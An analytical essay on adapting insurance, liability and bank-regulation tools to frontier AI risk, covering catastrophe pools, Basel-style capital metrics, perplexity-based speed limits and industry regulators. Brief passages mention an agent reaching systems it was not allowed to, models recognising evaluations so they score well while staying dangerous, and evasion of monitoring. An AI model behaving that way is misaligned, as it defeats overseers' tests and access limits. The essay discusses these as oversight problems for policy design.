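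He would apply the law only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The insurer could not be a captive, which is owned by the company it insures, and the policy could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool like the nuclear insurance pool if the developers did not. Either body would have a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

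Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the coverage limit for smaller policies of this kind. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. A developer would hardly notice the premium, so the insurer's influence would come from its power to stop the developer from operating by refusing cover. But Trout says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be "a pyrrhic victory". If developers expect the government to step in before that happens, the threat will influence them much less.

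Competition between AI developers is another difficulty for a mutual insurer. Nuclear operators have long had a mutual, and they police one another partly because an accident at any plant would damage them all. But many of them sold electricity in areas where they had no competitor, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers, who compete for the same customers, might all vote for stricter rules that bind their rivals equally, or they might all prefer an insurer that scrutinizes them lightly.

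The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, because cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their own customers. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage the company from expanding a dangerous activity too quickly. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from wider use of AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

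### Which AI losses insurers can cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The table applies these tests to three kinds of loss, and its answers are rough judgements. "Model failure" means a fault in a model that many companies use, and "mass-casualty harm" means something like an engineered pandemic.

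| Test | AI-enabled cyber attack | Model failure | Mass-casualty harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss happen by chance? | Partly, since attackers choose their targets | Usually | Only if it is an accident |
| Can insurers estimate its likelihood and cost? | Roughly, but old claims are becoming less useful | Poorly, because models change within months | Hardly at all |
| Are customers' losses independent? | Not if they share a supplier | Not if they share a model | No |
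| Is there a limit to the loss? | Only if policies set one | Only if policies set one | No practical limit |
| Is the premium affordable? | For modest cover | For modest cover | Not for full cover |
| Can insurers avoid covering deliberate harm or encouraging carelessness? | Partly, though cover for ransoms may attract criminals | Partly, through inspection | Attackers can't insure themselves, and developers may take less care |

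The hardest condition for ordinary business insurance to meet is that claims be independent. An insurer might sell $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of making a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year. If 400 of the companies use the same model and a fault hits them all, it owes $4 billion. Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance by more than 30 people from insurers, universities and AI companies.

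Leung and colleagues think this dependence on a few models is the only really new problem for insurers, who have long dealt with errors and fraud. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar point to the Financial Times, saying that insurers might absorb one customer's very large loss but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers at once.

### What insurers cover now

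Most insurance against AI losses is unintended. An ordinary liability or cyber policy may not mention AI, so the insurer could have to pay for an AI failure it never considered when it set the premium. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

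Insurers have started to remove this cover. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't necessarily add a filed exclusion to every policy, and few policyholders have encountered one yet. But some exclusions are worded broadly enough to rule out a claim with only an incidental link to AI.

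Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were specialising. For example, Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance declines, and Coalition on fake video and audio. The comparison relies heavily on what insurers advertise, so it doesn't show what they would pay. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

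Neither kind of policy offers much protection against a catastrophe. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* (in Romanian) reports that cyber policies usually exclude injuries and physical damage, and Trout expects existing policies to also exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to provide suitable cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that the prospectus called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving". *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has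 also given indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

### Nuclear-style pools and catastrophe bonds

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They call losses above about $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them almost uninsurable by private markets. The $20 trillion accident is 400 times that threshold. To cover societal-scale losses, they suggest combining several sources of money, most of which governments or investors have tried elsewhere.

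The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a system of liability and insurance for American nuclear power plants, which electricity companies had been reluctant to build without insurance. The Act directs all claims to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. Owners of all the country's reactors then share up to about $13 billion more, which they pay only after an accident. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and the government is the last resort for anything beyond it.

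Within days of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers were giving evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the shared layer was never needed.

A shared liability pool for AI might make each of six leading developers liable for up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them, for a total of up to $60 billion. If each had a 1% yearly chance of such an accident, accidents at its five rivals would cost a developer up to $500 million a year on average, which would give it a good reason to pay for inspectors. But if an accident led governments to shut down frontier models everywhere, all six developers would have to pay just as their revenue fell.

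Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. An insurer that wanted $1 billion of protection would have investors put $1 billion into a trust. The investors might earn 4% a year from the trust's safe assets and another 6%, or $60 million a year, from the insurer. If a defined catastrophe occurs before the bond matures, the insurer takes some or all of the $1 billion to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back. Since the money is already in the trust, victims don't depend on the investors' ability to pay later.

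Insurers use catastrophe bonds mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used them for earthquake cover in California. The bonds are expensive because investors have to set aside the full amount of the cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that they make up about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

An AI bond would also need a clear trigger. Seismograph readings can show whether an earthquake was strong enough to trigger a bond, but investigators might take months to decide whether AI caused a blackout. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had complicated conditions and released money for COVID-19 only in spring 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

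Some researchers hope that the price of an AI catastrophe bond would show what investors think of the risk. It might for a survivable accident, if developers gave investors enough information to judge that risk, but it would show little about the risk of extinction, which market prices mostly don't reflect.

### Terrorism insurance and the danger of free protection

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers quickly withdrew terrorism cover, and construction projects stopped because lenders required that cover. In 2002 Congress made insurers offer it again and promised to share the losses. An insurer now first bears losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of policy. The government then pays 80% of the rest, subject to an annual limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums and $3 billion of claims would pay $1.4 billion,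 and the government would pay $1.6 billion.

The programme brought insurers back into the market and paid no claims in its first two decades. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the protection, but the government can recover some of its costs afterwards through a charge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, charges insurers premiums and pays the Treasury for its guarantee.

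A badly designed government backstop for AI could be worse than none because it could make developers less careful. If the government capped the developer's liability at $50 billion and paid for everything above that, the owners' expected loss in the original example would fall from $15 billion to $0.5 billion. They would bear 0.25% of the expected harm instead of 7.5%, so they would have even less reason to adopt the safeguard. Price-Anderson includes such a cap, so copying it for AI could have this effect unless something else restrained developers.

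Developers may expect the government to help after a disaster even if it refuses to offer a backstop. Trout and colleagues argue that a promise made beforehand at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as premiums, better security or more openness. The government could also pay victims immediately and then recover the money from the developer, up to the company's whole value, so that its owners aren't protected.

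A flat fee would do little to encourage AI developers to be careful. The United States pays for some oil-spill damage from a fund that collects the same tax on every barrel, whether the company is careful or reckless. Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for moral hazard, and acceptable only alongside strict regulation.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary damages compensate victims for the harm they suffered. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to add punitive damages when an accident shows that an AI developer also risked a larger disaster, one it could not have paid for.

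Imagine that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, of which the owners of the $1.5 trillion company face $150 million. If the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the court would calculate

punitive damages = expected harm the owners don't face / chance of the smaller accident = $1.85 billion / 0.1 = $18.5 billion

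Across many such models, the damages would on average make up the missing amount. The developer would pay while it was still solvent, which would give it a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

American law would have to change for this to work. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, that would limit the award to less than $1 billion, about 5% of what the formula requires. Some states don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so insurers there would have no reason to police this part of the risk. Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about the approach, since limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure.

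A lawsuit also needs a victim, so it would be hard for anyone to sue over the malicious code that a reviewer rejected in AISI's July exercise, even though that is the kind of near miss that should worry a developer. Large damages for near misses could tempt companies to hide them, so Weil's proposal would work better if the law already required companies to report incidents.

### If nobody is left to claim

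Supporters argue that insurance can help prevent extinction, even though no one would be left to make or pay a claim, because premiums and conditions apply beforehand. If an insurer covers only developers that have proved they can shut their models down, a developer that wants cover will do that work whether or not anyone could ever make a claim.

The reply is right about conditions but less convincing about an insurer's motives. An insurer that will never have to pay for extinction has no financial reason to include it in the premium. It will reward safeguards that prevent survivable accidents, and Trout hopes that many of these will also make extinction less likely. That seems plausible for stronger security and reliable shutdown. But an insurer would gain nothing by demanding a safeguard that mattered only in the worst case. It might even favour a training method that eliminated small,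 visible failures but left a rare and much worse one.

A government could charge developers for the risk that insurers ignore. Trout has suggested that it collect premiums for uninsurable disasters and spend the money on safety. For extinction, this would be a tax on dangerous activity, with no payout. The rate would be hard to set because experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least a factor of 100. For the $18.5 trillion of harm that the example company could not pay for, a fair yearly charge would be $185 billion if the risk was 1% a year and $1.85 billion if it was 0.01%. The higher charge is more than twice Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace, and the lower one is less than 3% of it. The government would therefore probably do better to require particular safeguards than to rely on the price.

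### What insurance supervisors can do

Insurance supervisors can make insurers find out how much AI risk they already have, but making developers buy cover would take a new law. Trout and colleagues want American state supervisors and Lloyd's to collect figures on AI policies, premiums and claims. Counting AI policies would miss most of the exposure, because most of it is in policies that don't mention AI. Supervisors would also need to ask which models an insurer's largest customers depend on.

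They could then give every insurer the same scenario, such as a leading model producing faulty output for five days before anyone notices. Each insurer would estimate its claims across all its policies and how much it would recover from reinsurers. The combined estimates might show that many insurers were relying on the same few reinsurers. Trout and colleagues suggest that Britain's PRA, Lloyd's and the US Treasury's insurance office commission such scenarios.

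A supervisor can also set a date by which every policy must say whether it covers AI. Lloyd's did this for cyber risk after the NotPetya attack, as Leung and colleagues recount. Clear wording shows customers what their policies don't cover, but many insurers would comply by excluding AI. In the United States, state supervisors review many standard policies and can object to an exclusion. If they approve it, the insurer is safer, but accident victims may find that the company responsible can't pay. If they reject it, insurers may raise prices or leave the state. Supervisors could allow the exclusion only if the insurer offered to sell the excluded cover separately, but in many states that would require legislation. Most of these reviews don't apply to insurers that specialise in unusual risks, which are the most likely to insure a frontier developer.

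Supervisors have the most influence through capital requirements. British and EU insurers must hold capital for a one-in-200-year loss, and the rules already count pandemics among the possible causes. If a supervisor decided that a shared model failure was at least that likely, the insurer with 1,000 customers would need capital for the $4 billion claim on top of its usual $100 million. If investors wanted a 10% yearly return, the extra $4 billion would cost $400 million a year. That is $1 million for each of the 400 customers that use the shared model, compared with expected claims of $100,000 each.

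Many companies that used the popular model would buy less insurance or none. But a company that used a less common model would pay much less, so the rule would discourage everyone from depending on the same one. The developer of the popular model would pay none of this charge directly. It would have a reason to make the model safer only if customers began to leave, or if insurers charged customers less for using a model that had passed an independent inspection.

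## Can bank regulation be adapted to AI developers?

Raising an insurer's capital requirement doesn't oblige the developer of a dangerous model to do anything. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes rules for developers, modelled on Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis. Mehta would start with a voluntary trial in the United States and hopes legislation would follow.

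Mehta thinks AI safety policy has the same gap that bank regulation had before 2008. Developers and governments mostly test one model at a time, and nobody watches for dangers that build up across several companies. People who discover a danger also have no reliable way to report it to someone who can act on it. His plan covers the models that developers use internally, which are often their strongest and which most laws ignore until release.

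### From an incident report to a response

Under Mehta's plan, if a developer's testers found that an internal agent had got into systems it was not supposed to reach, they would send a report in a standard format to a government clearing house. The report would set out the evidence, where the company uses the agent and how well the agent is secured. The clearing house would judge how serious the problem was and pass the report to one of four working groups, in this case the one for loss of control. (The others cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the theft or sabotage of models.) The group would follow a plan agreed beforehand, which might include cutting the agent off from the network. Developers' staff could serve in these groups but would have to step aside when a report concerned their own employer.

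The clearing house would also look for the same problem at different companies, since developers share cloud providers, training data and testing software. If a clearing house had promptly received reports of the incidents that OpenAI and AISI disclosed in July, it could have told every other developer to check its own tests. Looking for shared problems seems the most useful idea to take from macroprudential regulation, though Mehta acknowledges that bank supervisors took decades to build the reporting that lets them map links between banks.

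Mehta's choice of clearing house is less convincing. Reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, and CAISI, a federal centre that tests AI models, would assess the technical evidence. Neither can legally demand such reports. The Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic's models, so developers might hesitate to send the department evidence against their own products. American aviation avoids this problem by having pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA, which can't take away their licences. Mehta does worry that a government could use the reports to spy on developers or punish those it disliked. He suggests limiting by law how the reports can be used, and having the scheme expire unless legislators renew it.

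### Turning risk into requirements

Mehta's equivalent of a bank's risk-weighted assets is "effective compute-at-risk", a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is effective training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. *A* is autonomy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry). *R* is reach, the share of users and other systems that the model could affect, measured against the most widely used model. A powerful model sealed inside a test machine would have a reach close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for such models in case someone later connects them to other systems.

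His worked example is a hypothetical research agent that about 400 people use inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy software on its own, so *A* is 0.70. Other systems use some of what it writes, so *R* is 0.15.

ECAR = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the highest values it thinks possible, 0.85 for *A* and 0.25 for *R*, which give 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That puts the agent in the strictest tier of rules, which begins at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The agent is in that tier only because of the uncertainty, and a developer that wanted lighter rules would have to disclose more.

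Mehta's next measure is the time that "red teams", testers who try to make a model misbehave, have spent on it. He calls it cumulative red-team hours:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
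| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires at least 1,000 hours, so the agent is 412 short. Independent testers with full access could make up the difference in 412 hours, while the developer's own staff would need about 1,373. The developer therefore has a reason to give outsiders full access. But eight people could work 1,373 hours in about a month, so a rich company could easily meet the minimum with its own staff.

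The last measure is an "alignment robustness score" between 0 and 1, which records how consistently a model behaves safely when testers pressure it. The agent scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks. Together, the results would require the developer to restrict the agent's network connections, stop other systems from using what it writes until an auditor had checked it, give it no new users or tools, and arrange another independent evaluation.

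All the numbers in the example are illustrative. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, says a trial would have to set the thresholds, and reports no experiments.

Recent evidence suggests that the formula gives too much weight to training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (in Chinese). If the imaginary agent had taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, its ECAR would be 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> even with the highest values for *A* and *R*, less than half the threshold for the strictest tier. The word "effective" might let a regulator adjust *C* for better training methods, but developers would dispute the size of the adjustment.

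### Stricter rules for large developers and fast progress

Basel rules require the world's most important banks to hold extra capital. Mehta would similarly designate "Systemically Important AI Institutions", the developers whose failure would have serious consequences for the whole AI industry. FSOC can currently designate only financial companies, so this would take a new law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a good argument for aiming the law at companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. AI products now combine several models with other software, and a threshold based on one model's training soon goes out of date. McCandlish's disclosure supports their argument. But a law aimed at large companies could miss a small one that had altered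 a powerful open-weight model.

Mehta also borrows the countercyclical buffer, which lets regulators demand more capital when lending grows much faster than the economy. His requirements would tighten when a "Capability Surge Index" rose quickly, and relax when progress slowed. The index would mainly track how fast ECAR grew across the designated developers over weeks to a few quarters. The regulator would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide what to do.

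Mehta's index is flawed because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading model. If every developer made its agents twice as autonomous in a year, the leader would still score 1 and the others' scores would stay the same. The ECAR part of the index would then show no surge unless training compute had also grown. Mehta adds results from tests of dangerous capabilities and agents' skills, which should catch some of what ECAR misses, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be better.

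### Where the comparison with banks fails

Calling Mehta's requirements "buffers" is misleading, because they don't work like bank capital. Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever made its loans go bad, but a thousand hours of testing won't limit the harm if the model then does something the testers missed. The restrictions on a model's connections and users are more like capital, because they can limit harm that nobody predicted, but they are closer still to a cap on lending.

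Mehta himself lists other differences. Accountants can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, but there is no such check on what a model can do. Traders reassess a bank's risk every day, and nobody does the same for a developer's safety. If a model spread out of control, no institution could step in as a central bank does with emergency loans. He also anticipates the objection that his ratios would give false assurance because they would look more rigorous than they are, and answers that a trial would show whether the measures work. That is a fair defence of a trial, but a law that treated a good score as permission to use a model would need much better evidence.

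Banks also manipulated the rules Mehta wants to copy. Large banks may calculate some of their own risk weights, and many chose assumptions that made their assets look safe. A later reform, called the output floor, limits how much a bank can gain by doing this. Suppose a bank's own model puts its risk-weighted assets at £50 billion, while the regulator's standard method gives £100 billion. The bank has to use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or £72.5 billion. With a 10% capital requirement, it then needs £7.25 billion of capital instead of £5 billion. Mehta wants a similar safeguard for AI. There would be standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and developers would publish both the standard score and their own. But the banking safeguard has been slow to take effect. The Basel Committee, which writes the standards, agreed on the output floor in 2017, before the first GPT model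 appeared in 2018, and Britain is due to start phasing it in only in January 2027.

A model that recognised Mehta's standing set of tests could get a perfect robustness score and still be dangerous, a problem that doesn't arise when supervisors stress-test mortgages. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (in Chinese) reports that Anthropic's recent models improve with size on the company's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models have also become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

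### A speed limit measured by perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities and not cross each limit until people had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Citing Reuters, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

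Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower scores mean better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's own unpublished code. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and 0.76 means about 47%.

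A common limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies. Microsoft achieved this by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data, where it scored 0.819, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The comparison works because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Other developers divide it differently, and a limit for all of them would need a shared set of test data that no developer had trained on.

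In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which later teaches the model to solve problems and write code, can make it far more capable with almost no change in perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's internal score of overall capability.

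| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Perplexity would also have misled a regulator that tightened its rules only when progress was fast. By OpenAI's figures, perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models learned to reason in that time. Mehta's requirements might have been relaxed if his index had relied on perplexity.

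Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to evade. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) (in Chinese), a developer could change its training to worsen the perplexity figure without worsening the model, with almost no downside. Banks made their assets look safer in a similar way. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan is criticising a rival's plan, but the perplexity figures in the table are OpenAI's own.

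Kaplan would add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. In late November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggested.

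Bank regulators made a similar compromise by using both a risk-weighted ratio and a cruder leverage ratio, because a bank that manipulates one may still fail the other. However, a bank at least has to report its capital in its accounts. The evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure, so Kaplan's additional measures could become less reliable just when a limit depends on them.

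### An industry body, private regulators or auditors

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested a different financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, paid for by American brokers, that writes rules and inspects brokers under the SEC's supervision. His version would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but developers would later have to pass the tests to release a model in the United States. Independent experts would hold a majority on the new body's board. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day or so, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with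 the legal power to block unsafe models.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing in July. The article's main concern is independence. Before 2008, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. The article therefore proposes letting developers pay for testing equipment, but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe.

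That separation matters more for AI than for brokers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one without much risk to its funding. An AI body funded equally by six developers would get a sixth of its budget from each. Even FINRA's independence has not always been enough. Its own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed signs of Allen Stanford's and Bernard Madoff's frauds. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) concludes from financial history that such a body could only ever be one part of AI regulation.

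An American industry body would also need legislation, partly because competitors could break antitrust law by agreeing to delay their products. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) (in French) reported in September that President Trump and several of his allies in Congress did not want to constrain the industry. The Constitution may be another obstacle. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on this by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thinks the government lacks the capacity to detect the dangers itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that blocked a release overnight could be challenged on the same grounds.

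The White House had no settled procedure to follow, so it has improvised one. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". This was in effect a licence, but with no published standards that a developer could prepare for.

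Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private companies to act as regulators. As Mehta summarises their plan, the government would set the results it wanted, developers would buy oversight from competing regulators, and the government would audit the regulators. Competition might attract better technical staff than a government salary can, but it might also reward leniency. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a federal regulator known for being more lenient, and within a year it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America to avoid collapse. Congress later abolished that regulator. Licensing would therefore work only if the government had enough expertise of its own to spot a lax regulator and was willing to shut it down.

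Mandatory audits are a more modest idea. Google called in June for audits of frontier models under government oversight. An audit is useful only if the auditor can see the evidence and act on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that is when the auditor reports to the public. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, and they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

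Bank examiners avoid much of this problem. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, they mostly keep what they find secret, and they can order changes without publishing the reasons. An AI inspector with similar powers could read everything METR had to leave out. But the public would have to trust the inspector, and secrecy has sometimes hidden weak supervision of banks.

### Financial regulators or AI authorities

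New York has given a financial regulator part of the job of overseeing AI developers. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the department has set for financial firms' cyber incidents since 2017. The penalties are weak. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The office will still be a useful test of how well bank supervisors can oversee AI.

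California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency-services office. An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws depend mostly on publication and reporting, so they give officials information but much less control over a model than a bank supervisor has over a bank.

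SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point, but according to IT之家, McCandlish now says that relying on it alone left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The lower threshold would probably bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law. Congress could override state laws such as SB 53. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

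The EU's AI Act divides the work most clearly. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Financial supervisors oversee banks' and insurers' own high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. Some dangers fall outside both remits, for example when hundreds of banks build a model that passed its tests into their decision-making. Hacker and colleagues treat such integration as a separate source of systemic risk and want regulators to coordinate more closely.

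The EU's division makes more sense than New York's. Few of the specialists who can judge frontier models work for governments, so it would be wasteful to spread them across several agencies. A financial regulator would also have to neglect one of its jobs if a banking crisis and an AI emergency happened at the same time. The best argument for New York's approach is that its department already exists and has experienced examiners, while a new AI agency could take years to build. The federal alternative has also been unstable. In 2025 the government changed CAISI from a safety institute into a centre focused on standards and innovation.

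### What financial regulators could still supply

An AI authority considering ordering a developer to stop would want to know who else the order would hurt. Bank supervisors can find out which banks use the developer's models, which have lent to it, and which have lent to the companies that build its data centres. In return, the AI authority could tell supervisors which models had failed their tests, so banks could stop using them before the failure became public. Both would need legal permission to exchange confidential information, because a leak could move share prices or help an attacker.

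Financial regulators could also lend examiners, who know how to check whether safety staff report to sales staff, whether managers ignored a warning, and whether the company fixed the problems found in the last inspection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that examiners could trace to a company's records, as they do with a bank's reported capital. These include how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

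The SEC could remove a smaller obstacle by issuing guidance on how a newly listed company can share safety data, which would make the next such disclosure less risky. Before Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, thezvi had warned that Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December, when restrictions following its share offering ended, and that shareholders might ask why the figures were not in the prospectus. Anthropic published them on 4 December.

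AI regulators can learn the most from finance about international cooperation. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force, but its members implement them through their own laws and review one another's work. In 2014 the committee publicly rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". China has been a member since 2009. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan, by contrast, doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Regulators could copy the committee's technical standards and peer reviews fairly easily, but the pressure to comply would be harder to copy. A bank that wants a branch in New York or London needs permission from regulators there, while anyone in either city can download an open-weight model.
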